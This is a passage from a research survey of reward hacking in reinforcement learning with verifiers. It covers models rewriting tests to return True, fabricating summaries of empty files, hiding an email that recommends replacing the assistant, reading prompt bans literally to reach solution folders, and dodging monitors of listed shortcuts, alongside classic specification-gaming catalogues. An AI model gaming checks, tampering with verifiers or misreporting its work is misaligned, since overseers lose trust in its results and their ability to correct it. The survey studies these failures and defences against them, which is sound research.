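A gap can also stay unused because the policy never samples an output that exploits it, and training can reinforce only sampled outputs. In a run with 20,000 groups of 16 outputs, a trick that the policy tries once in a thousand outputs will appear about 320 times, while one that it tries once in a million will probably never appear. A rare trick is most likely to be reinforced on difficult problems, where it may be the only output in its group that the verifier accepts.

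*Countdown-Code* (Khalifa, Khan and colleagues, 2026) tested how much the starting policy matters. The task is the Countdown numbers game, where the player combines a set of numbers to reach a target. The model receives a file containing the puzzle and a file that tests the solution, and it can edit both, so it can earn the reward by changing the target or making the test always pass. This is tampering rather than exploiting an oversight in the test, but GRPO reinforces both in the same way. A hidden program checked every answer against the original puzzle.

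Khalifa and colleagues applied reinforcement learning directly to eight models, and only two learned to cheat. They then took models that hadn't learned to cheat, fine-tuned them on about 15,600 solutions written by OpenAI's o4-mini, and repeated the reinforcement learning. They had filtered the solutions in a common way, by keeping every one that passed its test. About 1.2% of them, fewer than 200, passed by cheating, which o4-mini occasionally did when it couldn't solve a puzzle.

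After fine-tuning, the models still rarely cheated. But Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen3-8B began cheating within 100 steps of reinforcement learning, and eventually cheated in 80% to 90% of outputs. Llama-3.1-8B almost never cheated, even though it had seen the same examples. Smaller models were in between. Llama-3.2-3B stayed below 20%, but it reached about 80% after fine-tuning on 2,000 solutions of which at least 5% were cheats.

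The examples also influenced which trick the models used. Qwen2.5-7B nearly always rewrote the test to return "True". Qwen2.5-3B, which had found its trick through reinforcement learning alone, left the test unchanged and changed the target to a number it could reach.

### Predicting the damage from a verifier's rankings

Even if a verifier's average error rate is a poor guide to its effect on a model, another property might predict that effect. *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* tests two such properties. In its task, a program allows or blocks a request according to a list of access rules, and the model has to explain which features of the request led to the decision. There are only 124,416 possible requests, so another program can work out exactly which features mattered. The true score runs from 0 to 1 and goes down if the model omits a relevant feature or cites an irrelevant one.

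One candidate is *selection error*, the chance that a verifier scores the worse of two explanations higher. Choosing at random would give a selection error of 0.5. The other is whether the verifier is *optimistic*, scoring explanations too high on average, or *pessimistic*, scoring them too low. Both can be calculated before training. The team then trained a 4-billion-parameter model for 150 steps with each verifier. The model's true score before training was 0.731. Where the table gives two results, they come from runs with different random seeds.

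| What the verifier checks | Selection error | True score after training |
|---|---|---|
| The relevant features, exactly | 0 | 0.838, 0.905 |
| The relevant features, misreading each with 5% probability | 0.043 | 0.821 |
| The relevant features, misreading each with 30% probability | 0.308 | 0.641 |
| Whether the cited features are enough to settle the decision | 0.208 | 0.667, 0.639 |
| Only whether the stated decision is right | 0.504 | 0.714 |

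The verifier that checks whether the cited features are sufficient is optimistic, because adding features to a sufficient set never makes it insufficient. The model learned to pad its explanations, and in one late example it cited eight features when three would have been enough. In the run that ended at 0.667, the verifier's own score was 0.940.

The verifier that checks only the decision has the worst selection error but did less damage, because GRPO learns only from reward differences within a group of outputs. The model nearly always stated the right decision, so in 137 of the 150 steps every output earned the full reward and the model learned nothing. Another verifier used an outdated list that lacked one access rule. By the end it scored explanations more than 0.3 too low, but the model finished about as well as with the exact verifier, because the scores still put explanations in nearly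 the right order.

Optimistic verifiers did 2.3 times as much damage as pessimistic ones for the same selection error, after the team adjusted for steps without any signal. In ten further runs with other software and models, the verifier that encouraged padding again produced a worse model than the exact verifier did, but by 0.017 to 0.096, compared with 0.218 originally. None of the team's explanations for the smaller effect held up. Selection error and optimism therefore seem useful for predicting the kind of failure, at least on this task, but not its size.

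### A race between guessing and improving

Two reward functions can give a model equal reward at the start of training and still lead to opposite results. In *Honesty Is a Race*, Bottman and Oblomkov (2026) study a model that judges whether a Python function is correct. If it answers "buggy", it must supply an input on which the function fails, and a program can confirm the failure. No test can confirm the answer "correct". The model therefore receives a reward of b for answering "correct", without any check, and r for answering "buggy" with a valid counterexample.

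On a buggy function, "correct" is a bluff that always pays b. An honest attempt pays r only if the counterexample works. If this happens with probability p (a success rate here, not acceptance), an attempt is worth pr on average, and GRPO favours attempts over bluffs when

pr / b > 1

For example, with a success rate of 70% and b = 1, an attempt is worth 0.84 if r is 1.2, so it loses, and 1.05 if r is 1.5, so it wins. Bottman and Oblomkov tested this prediction in seven settings, and no run that started with a ratio above 1 ended with the model bluffing nearly all the time.

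When the ratio is below 1, the outcome depends on whether the model improves quickly enough. Experiments showed this with puzzles in Datalog, a simple logic language, where the model had to decide whether a statement follows from given facts and rules. Some runs used a checker that rewarded only valid attempts, while others used a lottery that rewarded attempts at random, at a rate equal to the model's initial success rate. At a ratio of 0.95, all four runs with the checker fell towards bluffing and then recovered, giving the honest verdict on 68% to 85% of the relevant puzzles after 160 steps. Training with the checker had raised the success rate of attempts from 77% to about 86%, which pushed the ratio above 1 before the attempts died out. Every lottery run collapsed, because the lottery did not reward the model for getting better at its attempts.

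The same comparison may explain an odd result from Egashira and colleagues. When writing "python" earned a reward only 80% of the time, the Qwen model started to collapse but began to recover after about 100 steps. Writing the word earned an average reward of about 0.8 when the model got the sum wrong. With a correct verifier, this model learns to get about 86% of sums right, so doing the sum can eventually earn a higher average reward than writing the word. When the word always earns the reward, doing the sum can never earn more.

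Bottman and Oblomkov's full condition has a term for the functions that really are correct:

p̃r / b > 1 + κ

Here p̃ is the success rate, weighted towards the items on which the model still gives both verdicts. κ measures how strongly training on correct functions pushes the model to answer "correct" on buggy ones too, which is another effect of shared weights. κ is large early in training and shrinks as the model becomes consistent on correct functions, so a run can start with a ratio above 1 and still get worse before it gets better. At a ratio of 1.25, two models trained on code almost stopped reporting bugs and were still recovering when training ended.

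Removing the correct functions from the training data removes κ. In the one run where Bottman and Oblomkov tried this, the model reported 92% of bugs after 10 steps, compared with 26% when the data included correct functions, but by step 30 it labelled every correct function buggy. Rewarding counterexamples too heavily had a similar but milder effect. At a ratio of 2, both code models recognised correct functions about as often as before training. At a ratio of 3, they recognised only 45% and 52% of them, down from 80% and 74%.

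The models that collapsed on Datalog still distinguished the two kinds of puzzle internally. Bottman and Oblomkov had fitted a simple classifier to the model's activations before training, and it still separated the two kinds well afterwards, although the model now gave nearly every puzzle the same answer.

Because the success rate matters so much, they suggest rewarding honest attempts generously at first and reducing that reward once the model has improved. On harder Datalog puzzles, they first trained a model by rewarding only valid proofs and refutations. They then switched to a reward for honest attempts at which the original model's ratio was 0.92. In three runs, the model never gave the honest verdict on less than 67% of the relevant puzzles. When they trained the original model with that reward from the start, that share fell to between 4% and 15% and had recovered to at most 47%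 after 160 steps.

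## Comparison with the classic catalogues of gaming

Researchers collected examples of specification gaming for years before anyone trained language models with verifiers. Three collections became standard references.

*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016), by Amodei and colleagues, argues that reward hacking has general causes beyond individual designers' mistakes. Many of its examples are hypothetical. A cleaning robot rewarded for seeing no mess could close its eyes, and one rewarded according to how much bleach it uses could pour the bleach down the drain.

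*The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (2018), by Lehman and colleagues, collects real cases. Digital evolution breeds programs or simulated creatures by copying the ones that score best on a *fitness function* and randomly changing the copies. Lehman and colleagues asked researchers in the field for anecdotes and chose 32 of the 90 submissions. Two of their four categories involve gaming: fitness functions that don't capture the intended goal, and bugs that evolution exploits. The other two cover legitimate solutions that surprised the researchers.

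*Specification gaming examples in AI* (Krakovna, 2018) merged the existing lists into one and restricted it to behaviours that are "clearly hacks, not just suboptimal solutions". The list had about 60 entries by 2020, when Krakovna and colleagues published the article that defines specification gaming.

We can't estimate how often gaming happens from any of these collections, because researchers sent in the cases they remembered and nobody counted the experiments in which nothing odd occurred.

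### Six examples by cause

| Example | What the score measured | What earned a high score | Cause |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repairing a sorting program | whether the output was in order | always returning an empty list | requirement left out |
| Boat race | green blocks hit along the track | circling to hit the same blocks | requirement left out |
| Braking a landing aircraft | low force on the aircraft and pilot | a force so large that the number overflowed to zero | fault in the simulated world |
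| Jumping creatures | height of the jump | knocking two body parts together, which a collision bug turned into a launch | fault in the simulated world |
| Repairing a program to match stored outputs | difference from the stored files | deleting the files | interference with the measurement |
| Grasping an object | a person's judgement from a camera image | holding the hand between camera and object | interference with the measurement |

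Lehman and colleagues put both program-repair cases under the same heading, although one program exploits a weak test by returning an empty list and the other destroys the test by deleting the files. The grasping example is harder to classify because the hand blocked the evaluator's view but didn't alter the feedback process. Krakovna and colleagues discuss it as inaccurate human feedback.

In several cases, the system gamed the task again after the first repair. One researcher bred creatures to jump and scored them by the greatest height their centre of gravity reached. Some creatures grew into tall towers that never moved. The researcher then measured how far the creature's lowest block rose from the ground, and evolution produced a top-heavy pole that fell over and swung its foot into the air. In another project, a program searching for low-energy arrangements of carbon put all the atoms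 at the same point. After the physicists forbade this, the program found an arrangement that broke another physical law, and the physicists ended the collaboration.

### Flipping the block

Krakovna and colleagues describe a robot arm that was supposed to stack a red Lego block on a blue one. Its reward was the height of the red block's bottom face while the arm wasn't touching the block. The arm learned to turn the red block upside down.

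If we treat both blocks as cubes with sides of length s, we can see why this worked:

| Final position of the red block | Height of its bottom face | Intended? |
|---|---|---|
| Upright on the table | 0 | no |
| Upright on the blue block | s | yes |
| Upside down on the table | s | no |

Flipping the block earns as much reward as stacking it and takes less skill. The actual reward was a height rather than a pass/fail verdict, but a verifier that accepted any height of at least s would accept every correct stack and also wrongly accept the flipped block. The same kind of coverage gap lets "return x" pass the absolute-value tests.

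Krakovna and colleagues name two missing criteria. The red block's top face should be above its bottom face, and its bottom face should line up with the top face of the blue block. The first criterion rejects the flipped block but would still accept a red block standing upright on another object of height s, which the second criterion rejects.

### What changes with a language model

The boat collected reward throughout the race, so it could increase its total by repeating a small success. This isn't possible when a verifier gives one finished answer a single score of 0 or 1. The problem can return when developers reward individual reasoning steps. In their survey of training operations, Zhang and colleagues cite work in which adding up step rewards encouraged a model to exploit the highly rewarded steps. Scoring the whole answer by its worst step reduced the problem.

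The classic cases often differ from those involving language models in whether the system could have produced a correct output. Evolution often found a proper solution once researchers closed the loophole. The simulated creatures, for example, learned other ways of moving. Language models often game tasks they can't solve. Most of the label lists in the train puzzles came from the harder tiers, and o4-mini occasionally cheated at Countdown when it couldn't find a solution. The user then loses little in quality, since the alternative was a wrong answer or none. But accepting the output hides the failure, and training then reinforces the gaming.

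The two cases differ in whether the system could tell what was meant. The robot arm received no description of its task apart from the reward. A language model usually has a prompt, and the prompt for the train puzzles asked for a general rule. The model listed labels instead, so "it did what we asked" is a poor defence of the model, though a good one of the arm.

A clear instruction doesn't guarantee success, though. In *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents*, Çağatan and Zhao (2026) gave language models text versions of the AI Safety Gridworlds, a 2017 set of small test environments. Several of these have an observed reward and a hidden score for what the designer wanted. The prompts did not state the goal, but telling Qwen3-235B-Instruct to complete laps in the grid version of the boat race raised its hidden score from −9 to 22, out of a maximum of roughly 45. The reasoning version scored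 48 without being told. Çağatan and Zhao conclude that an unclear prompt isn't the main reason for the failure. However, the Instruct model's observed reward was −20 before it was told the goal, so it was playing badly by both measures and not really gaming the reward.

The classic failures were often easier to notice. Anyone who watches the boat go in circles can see that something is wrong, and the scores were often suspicious too. The aircraft brakes scored nearly perfectly almost at once, and an evolved player of the Atari game Q\*bert scored nearly a million points when the previous record was about 24,000. A verifier that returns 0 or 1 can't produce such an outlier, because a gamed answer and a correct one both earn 1. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* suggests capping rewards as a partial defence against gaming, but the cap built into these rewards also removes a useful warning sign.

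*Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* points out that most research infers reward hacking from later evaluations, probes, held-out tests or anecdotes, because the true reward of a single output is unavailable. Older failures could also be hard to see. In one geophysics project, an evolutionary algorithm produced underground rock layouts that scored very well, but it took an expert to recognise them as absurd.

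Researchers could often expose an evolved trick by changing the environment. In one experiment, simulated animals were supposed to learn which objects were poisonous, but food and poison always alternated, so evolution produced networks that ate every other item. Shuffling the order solved the problem. A written answer is even easier to recheck because it doesn't change, so Helff and colleagues could run the same answer on a renamed puzzle without querying the model again.

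That advantage is weaker when the output is a program, since a program can behave differently in different conditions. Lehman and colleagues describe an extreme example, in which the researcher Charles Ofria tried to stop digital organisms from evolving faster replication. He tested each mutant separately and deleted those that replicated faster than their parents. The organisms evolved to recognise the test's inputs and stop replicating. When Ofria made the inputs match the normal environment, organisms evolved that only sometimes performed the tasks that sped up their replication, so some of them passed the test. He finally succeeded by tracking replication rates in the normal environment.

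### Incomplete checks and tampering

Zhang and colleagues separate three requirements for a program that computes rewards. *Execution reliability* means the check runs properly, so that a server failure doesn't count as a wrong answer. *Specification adequacy* means the acceptance conditions capture the intended task. *Verifier integrity* means the policy can't interfere with the mechanism that applies those conditions.

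The label lists and the Dafny program that returned 0 for every input exploited inadequate specifications, while the models that rewrote the test in Countdown tampered with the verifier. Both kinds of gaming can earn a reward of 1, but tampering changes which outputs the verifier accepts, and this can affect other outputs too. When one evolved program deleted the target files, the others in its population also received perfect scores.

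One can tell the two apart by checking the output again with the tests and reference files write-protected. The empty list still passes the sorting test, while the program that deleted the files fails. The two also need different remedies. Access controls can protect a file of expected results, and a test that the output contains all the original numbers would reject the empty list, but neither remedy would solve the other problem.

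Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, call the line between gaming and tampering "somewhat imprecise". A reward function that accounted for the effects of tampering could prohibit all of it. In Countdown, for example, the reward could depend on the test file being unchanged. If the designer forgets this condition, rewriting the test looks like any other exploit of an inadequate specification.

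The distinction between tampering and an inadequate specification is still useful to developers, though the point about definitions is fair. Developers can often prevent tampering without knowing what a correct answer looks like, by keeping the checker where the model can't write to it, but they have to understand the task to make a specification adequate.

### The case that this is an old problem

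Ray treats verifier defects as one concrete class of the loopholes that have long concerned researchers in reinforcement learning. Skalse and colleagues provide the formal version of this view. They call two reward functions *hackable* if there are two policies, π and π′, for which

J₁(π) < J₁(π′) and J₂(π) > J₂(π′)

Here J₁ and J₂ are the expected total rewards under the two functions. If one function is the proxy and the other is the true reward, the condition means that a policy can improve on the proxy while getting worse at the real task.

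Their example is a robot that cleans an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, which matter equally. If the proxy rewards only the attic, it ranks cleaning the attic above cleaning the other two rooms, although the owner prefers two clean rooms to one. If the proxy rewards both the attic and the bedroom, no such reversal is possible, as long as the robot makes a fixed choice of rooms.

The proxy is no longer safe if the robot can choose at random. Cleaning only the attic, and only half the time, earns 0.5 from the proxy, while always cleaning the kitchen earns 0. The true rewards are 0.5 and 1, so the proxy ranks the worse policy higher. Skalse and colleagues prove more generally that when every random policy is allowed, two reward functions are unhackable only if one of them is constant or both rank all policies the same way.

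Language models sample their outputs, so the result applies to verifiers. Suppose one policy writes correct answers half the time and wrong answers otherwise, and the verifier accepts the correct ones and rejects the wrong ones. A second policy writes only wrong answers, but the verifier accepts 60% of them. Moving from the first policy to the second raises the reward from 0.5 to 0.6 and lowers true accuracy from 50% to zero.

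A verifier is also hackable if it rejects valid answers. A policy that is right 60% of the time, but always in a form the verifier rejects, gets no reward, while one that is right 50% of the time in an accepted form gets an average reward of 0.5. The definition therefore applies both to verifiers that reject valid answers and to those that accept invalid ones.

This breadth is also a weakness. Few people would say that the second policy games anything by writing its answers in the required form. The original MBPP tests are also hackable, yet training didn't widen their gap in the experiment with leaky test suites. Skalse and colleagues ask whether improving the proxy could ever lower the true reward, and they assume nothing about how training proceeds. They describe their definition as conservative.

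*Correlated Proxies* (2024), by Laidlaw and colleagues, defines reward hacking more narrowly. It starts from a base policy under which the proxy and the true reward are correlated. Reward hacking occurs when a policy optimised for the proxy earns a lower true reward than the base policy.

If the base policy is the model before training, the Qwen model that learned to write "python" meets this definition, since its accuracy collapsed. The model that learned to list labels apparently doesn't, because its score from the stricter verifier rose over training, even though many of its final outputs were shortcuts. A definition that excludes this run is too narrow for judging verifiers, because the developer would still be badly mistaken about what the model had learned.

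### The case that gaming without tampering is a finding

Developers did not expect programs that check answers to have this problem. The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) recommends rule-based validation wherever possible because it is "resistant to manipulation or exploitation". *DeepSeek-R1* discusses reward hacking as a limitation mainly for tasks such as writing, where a model has to assign the reward, and describes immense potential for solving any task that a verifier can evaluate effectively. In *2025 LLM Year in Review*, Karpathy called such rewards non-gameable. Even *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked*, from November 2026, opens by describing the verifier in mathematics and code as exact.

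The known exceptions in coding mostly involved tampering. Helff and colleagues list models that overwrote unit tests, replaced scoring functions while the program was running, deleted assertions, or ended a program early to get a passing score. A developer could regard these as security failures and still trust the check. The label lists undermine that trust because they passed a verifier that was running as designed.

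But the catalogues already contained a counterexample. In the sorting case, a program computed the score, the tests correctly checked the property they measured, and the empty list passed without any tampering. The mechanism is therefore old, and people who were confident in verifiable rewards overlooked published evidence. The work on language models adds controlled evidence, such as the two training runs that differed only in the verifier.

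### Old patterns in reasoning models

Nishimura-Gasparian, McCarthy and Lindner (2026), in *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models*, tested how often finished models game a task they are given. They built eight settings, which resemble the older examples in different ways:

| Setting | What counts as gaming | Closest older cause |
|---|---|---|
| Data entry | inventing a summary of an article whose file is empty | requirement left out |
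| Sales | recording an invalid sale to reach a quota | requirement left out |
| Multiple choice, rewarded action | choosing a misaligned action because it earns a high reward | requirement left out |
| Multiple choice, revealed score | choosing a wrong answer that the prompt says will score well | fault in the test |
| Coding, easy problems | passing every test, including one that expects a wrong result | fault in the test |
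| Coding, hard problems | the same | fault in the test |
| Customer service | giving the rating link to hostile customers less often than to friendly ones | interference with the measurement |
| Email assistant | hiding an email that recommends a replacement for the assistant | interference with the measurement |

The customer-service setting resembles the robot that closes its eyes, since the model avoids collecting bad ratings. The gaming rate is how much more often the model leaves out the rating link for hostile customers than for friendly ones. If it leaves out the link for 30% of hostile customers and 10% of friendly ones, the rate is 20 percentage points.

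In the coding settings, the test is faulty, so no correct program can pass, and a model can pass only by writing code that fits the mistake. In the data entry setting, a model can pass without making anything up. The script that checks the results requires three entries of 200 to 500 characters each. A 200-character note explaining that the file is empty would pass, and Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues wouldn't count it as gaming. In one printed example, Claude Sonnet 3.7 found the empty file, read the script, and made up a summary.

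All the frontier models, which were from 2025, gamed at least some of the time in most settings. Grok 4 had the highest average gaming rate, and Claude Sonnet 3.7 and Claude Opus 4 had the lowest. Average rates were highest in the easy coding, revealed-score and sales settings.

The sales result is open to another interpretation. Under the default prompt, the model's top priority is to reach its quota, and it should "avoid" discounts above 10%. A customer then offers to buy at a 21% discount. Recording that sale counts as gaming, but a person could reasonably read "avoid" as allowing an exception on the last day of the quarter. Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues acknowledge that some settings may be ambiguous, but reply that most had a low rate of gaming for at least one model, which suggests that the intended behaviour was clear enough to follow.

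They compared four pairs of open-weight models before and after reinforcement learning for reasoning. The gaming rate rose in every pair, by 32% to 170%. The average increase was 301% in the coding settings and 43% in the others. These are relative increases, so a rate of 5% would become about 20% in coding and 7% elsewhere.

Part of the increase may come from greater ability, since some of the earlier models couldn't get far enough in the complicated settings to game them. The comparison also can't separate tricks that training had rewarded from a general style of reasoning that makes gaming more likely. OLMo-3 32B, whose later version had also gone through preference training, showed the smallest increase. Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues find this unsurprising because the earlier version had already learned from reasoning written by two of the other models, QwQ-32B and DeepSeek-R1.

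Çağatan and Zhao also found old patterns in the gridworlds. In one gridworld, the agent should water tomatoes but can instead step on a bucket that makes every tomato look watered. GPT-5-mini earned an observed reward of 13.3 in this gridworld but a hidden score of 3.4. When they trained smaller Qwen models directly on the observed reward, the gap between the two scores widened. They attribute this to the models' initial competence, which led the models to settle on a locally rewarding strategy before trying the safe one.

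Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues tried to reduce gaming with two changes to the prompt. Telling models to skip any task they couldn't complete reduced gaming in data entry to 7% for Grok 4 and below 3% for every other model, but worked less well in coding. Forbidding the particular exploit in each setting lowered the average rate of every model except Claude Sonnet 3.7, whose rate was already low. This nearly eliminated gaming in sales, where it also removed the ambiguity about discounts, but had a smaller effect in coding. The researchers expect such prompts to work less well in practice, because developers would rarely know every exploit in advance.

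## Listing forbidden cases

Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues forbade exploits in the prompt, which leaves the reward unchanged. A developer who controls the training can also keep the verifier and list outputs or behaviours that receive no reward, or a penalty, even when the verifier accepts them.

If A is the accepted set and F₁ to Fₙ are the families of outputs on the list, the new accepted set is

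A′ = A \ (F₁ ∪ F₂ ∪ … ∪ Fₙ)

where the backslash means "without". Each entry removes one family and has no effect on any other output. If the family includes correct outputs, the entry also creates rejected valid answers.

In the absolute-value task, a developer who bans the function "return x" removes only one of the 214 million functions that pass the three tests. Another plausible mistake, returning x for positive inputs and 0 for negative ones, still passes. Banning the text "return x" would be even weaker, because the same function can be written as "return x + 0".

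The alternative is to state exactly what is allowed, which here means the correct value at all eleven inputs. With a list of bans, the verifier accepts any error the developer forgot to include, and training can reinforce it. If the developer instead leaves a valid output off a list of permitted ones, the verifier rejects a correct answer.

The effect of forbidding an output also depends on whether its reward is zero or negative. Suppose GRPO samples one forbidden output and three honest failures. If all four get a reward of 0, the model learns nothing from the group. If the forbidden output gets −1 instead, its advantage is −1.73 and each honest failure's is 0.58, so training shifts the model from the forbidden output toward honest failures.

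### Bans in formal verification

In *SpecRL*, Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) train models to write a specification for a finished Dafny program. The prover checks that the program meets the specification, but every program meets the postcondition "true". The reward adds 0.05 for output that contains readable code, 0.15 if it compiles, 0.30 if it verifies, and up to 0.50 for ruling out wrong results. An empty specification would therefore earn more (0.50) than an informative one that compiles but fails verification (0.20).

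The team gives a reward of 0 to specifications such as "ensures true" and "requires false" so that training doesn't favour empty specifications. It also gives 0 to outputs that alter the program or contain an "assume" statement, which makes the prover accept a claim without proof.

These bans still allow many weak specifications. One of the programs returns the largest element of an array of natural numbers, or −1 if the array is empty. The postcondition "the result is at least −1" is nearly useless, though not empty. To separate such specifications from better ones, the team uses *spectests*, which pair real inputs with wrong outputs. For the array [3, 1, 4, 1, 5], the wrong outputs are 14, 100 and 3, and for the empty array the wrong output is 99. "At least −1" rules out none of these and scores 0.50. Adding the requirement that the result for a non-empty array be its largest element rules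 out three and raises the score to 0.875.

The spectests are a list of forbidden cases, about 12 per program. In one experiment, the team stopped rewarding verification and stopped requiring it before running the spectests. The share of spectests that a 1.5-billion-parameter model's specifications ruled out rose from 22.2% to 29.4%, but the share of specifications that verified fell below the 1.7% measured before reinforcement learning. A specification can rule out every wrong output on the list by ruling out correct outputs too. The team didn't test training without the bans on empty specifications and altered code, so their contribution is unknown.

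*Verifier-Grounded Agentic RL for Provably Correct Code* (Ma, Zhang et al., 2026) combines a list of bans with an exact requirement. The models receive a formal specification and write the program and its proof. A model could cheat by weakening the specification or by telling the prover to assume what it should prove.

To catch the first kind of cheating, the researchers extract the specification from the submission and compare it with the original. The layout may differ, but the content of every clause must match. They don't have to anticipate the ways of weakening a specification, because only the original passes. They can't check the proof this way, since a program can have many valid proofs. Instead, they search for banned constructs: unchecked assumptions, axioms and lemmas without proofs, and directives that exclude code from verification.

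| Submission | Score |
|---|---|
| Fully verified, specification unchanged | 2 to 3 |
| Honest but incomplete proof | 0 to 1 |
| Verified with a changed specification | −1 to 0 |
| Nothing submitted | −1.5 |
| Banned proof construct | −2 or lower |

The untrained models failed these checks in 10% to 45% of submissions on one benchmark, depending on their size, mostly by rewriting a specification they had been told not to change. With the penalties in place, the rate fell in every run on that benchmark, and to nearly zero for the largest model. The researchers did not report a run without the checks, and even the simpler pass-or-fail reward they tried for comparison required a sound proof.

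The low failure rate is better evidence about the specification than about the proofs, because the check would count a forbidden construct as clean if it were missing from the list. In one episode, no program could satisfy the specification, so the model used an unchecked assumption to complete the proof. The prover reported that everything was proved, but the check caught the assumption. On its next turn, the model considered whether a differently worded assumption would pass the check. Ma, Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that the strength of this half of the check depends on how complete its list is.

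Neither half helps if the original specification is too weak. Tan had banned similar tricks, but the model still earned full reward with the cowbell program.

### A list that grows during training

*The Verification Horizon* (Alibaba's Qwen Team, 2026) applies a list of forbidden cases to the model's behaviour instead of its outputs. The model, a version of Qwen-Turbo, fixes bugs in real software projects, and tests check whether its patches work. Since the bugs come from public repositories, the model can sometimes find the original fix online and copy it. The objection is to how the model got the patch. The patch itself may be correct, so no test of it could reveal the copying.

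The team had already removed later commits from the repositories' histories and switched off network access where a task didn't need it. It then reviewed what the model did on its training tasks. Attempts that tampered with the test machinery passed 41% of the time, compared with 60% for all attempts, so this behaviour was no longer associated with success. Retrieving a solution was still associated with success, since 72% of the attempts that did so passed, though they made up only 4.3% of all attempts.

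To discourage such shortcuts, the team added a monitor that checks the whole record of an attempt, including commands, network requests and edited files, for listed patterns. These include searching for the original pull request or opening a page that shows the merged patch. A match reduces the reward. After each training interval, an AI reviewer inspects a sample of attempts, prioritizing those that passed the tests or triggered the monitor. The team adds any recurring new shortcut to the list before the next interval.

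These are the average results on three benchmarks of software bugs:

| | Without monitor | With monitor |
|---|---|---|
| Passed, no listed pattern ("clean") | 40.22% | 60.53% |
| Passed, listed pattern ("hacked") | 28.57% | 0.56% |
| All passes | 68.79% | 61.09% |

The last row, the sum of the other two, shows that the monitored model passed the tests less often. The model gained clean passes by replacing some, but not all, of the attempts that used listed shortcuts.

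The first two rows depend on the monitor's definition of hacking. A shortcut that isn't on the list would count as clean, and an attempt that opened a suspicious page without using it would count as hacked. The monitored model was also trained against the same list used to grade it. The figures are good evidence that it stopped the listed behaviours, but establishing how many of the clean passes were legitimate would require a judge that wasn't used in training.

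The Qwen Team concludes more broadly that no fixed reward function stays effective as a model improves, so the verifier must "co-evolve" with the model. In the unmonitored run, the rate of clean passes fell sharply late in training while the overall pass rate could stay high. This supports the claim that a fixed test suite can become unreliable during training. It is less certain that updating the list helps, because the team compared an updated monitor only with no monitor. A third run with a frozen list would have separated the effect of having a list from the effect of extending it.

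A developer can also use a judge to identify forbidden cases without listing them. According to the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), a model-based judge examined submissions that passed the tests, and those it classified as hacks earned zero. Such a judge can recognise shortcuts that nobody has written down, but it can also make mistakes that a model could learn to exploit.

### Forbidding shortcuts in the prompt

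A ban is easiest to add in the prompt, where it usually reduces gaming without ending it. *Hack-Verifiable Environments* (2026) compares three kinds of prompt for models playing games. The first gives only the rules, the second adds an instruction to follow them, and the third explicitly forbids hacking and unintended behaviour. Every model cheated less as the prompts became stricter, but cheating persisted even under the explicit ban.

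A summary of Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos Preview, *Reward Hacking*, includes a case where the ban seems to have backfired. Anthropic gave its models tasks that were impossible to complete honestly, with and without a prompt against hacking:

| Model and task | Hacked without the ban | Hacked with the ban |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos Preview, coding | 37.5% | 20.0% |
| Opus 4.6, coding | 45.0% | 37.5% |
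| Mythos Preview, computer use | 13.3% | 3.8% |
| Opus 4.6, computer use | 24.0% | 31.6% |

Models may also interpret a specific ban literally. In *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* (2026), some prompts prohibited the model from reading the contents of a folder that held the solution and the tests. After running both scripts in the folder, GLM-5.2 reasoned that the instruction prohibited reading them but did not mention running them. Gemini 3.1 Pro copied one of the grader's input files out of the folder.

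A general definition of reward hacking leaves less room for unlisted shortcuts. *Can escalation channels redirect reward hacking toward defect disclosure?* (2026) tests a prompt that defines reward hacking as any approach that earns a passing score without a correct, general solution, and tells the model to leave the task unfinished if it can't complete it without hacking. Hacking fell in most of the eight models, but six still hacked sometimes. The definition covers every shortcut, including those the developer hasn't thought of, but the model has to apply it to its own work.

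If a shortcut is banned only in the prompt, the model may still use it during training and the verifier may accept the result. GRPO then reinforces both using the shortcut and ignoring the ban.

Khalifa and colleagues tried the opposite approach, called *inoculation prompting*. While training two models on the Countdown game, they added a sentence to the prompt saying that overwriting the test was a way to pass, and both models did so nearly every time. When they removed the sentence after training, the cheating almost disappeared. The models had apparently learned to cheat when told about the loophole, rather than in general. This can limit the harm from a known loophole, but if a model earns nearly all its reward by overwriting the test, little of that reward encourages better arithmetic.

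### Whether the list ever ends

The main objection to listing forbidden cases is that nobody can complete the list. An agent that works for hours with a shell and a network connection has far more ways to reach a passing score than a model that writes one number, and a more capable agent will find more of them. The Qwen Team also notes that people often can't say everything they want until a counterexample reveals an omission. Automated search helps find loopholes, but somebody still has to decide whether a newly discovered behaviour is a shortcut or a clever solution.

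Closing one loophole can also leave related ones open. Ma, Mikek and colleagues (2026) encountered this in *SWE-Proof* while writing formal specifications for 500 real software bugs. One of the bugs is in Django, a tool for building websites. When Django deletes a database record, it should clear the identifier of the matching object in memory, but a fast route for simple deletions left the identifier in place.

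An audit of an early specification for the fix found two wrong programs that satisfied it. Both relied on the database's own record of deletions, which the fast route can't consult in practice without an extra query. The obvious repair was to add a clause forbidding each of these reads, but the researchers argue that patching clause by clause would leave room for wrong programs of the same kind that use some other difference the clauses don't cover.

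Instead, they rewrote the specification so that the program has no permission to read any of the database's fields. The program receives the information it is allowed to have through tokens that exist only in the proof and that it can't create. A program that tries to read the database's record now fails at the read, regardless of how it would use the result. *Multi-step SWE* (2026) describes a similar precaution for ordinary code. The agent's program runs under a user account that can neither write the reward file nor read the expected outputs, so nobody has to list the ways of misusing them.

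Ma, Mikek and colleagues then tried 20 programs designed to satisfy the new specification while doing something wrong. The verifier rejected 18, and one never reached it because the software couldn't translate it. The remaining program passed, but it was a correct solution that cleared the identifier in a different order, and it also passed the project's tests. The researchers also converted one of the rejected programs into a real patch, which failed a test that allows only one query.

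This specification still partly resembles a list of forbidden cases, because each part blocks a different group of attacks and removing any part would let a group through. The researchers didn't add the restriction on reading until an audit had found examples, and although 20 attacks failed, another could still succeed. But each discovery lets them block a whole group of attacks instead of a single case.

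Stating exactly what is allowed is also hard. Claude Opus 4.8 fixed 95% of the bugs when it received a correct specification and 85% when it had none. When it had to write its own specification, it did no better than with none, and only 56% of the specifications it wrote passed an audit.

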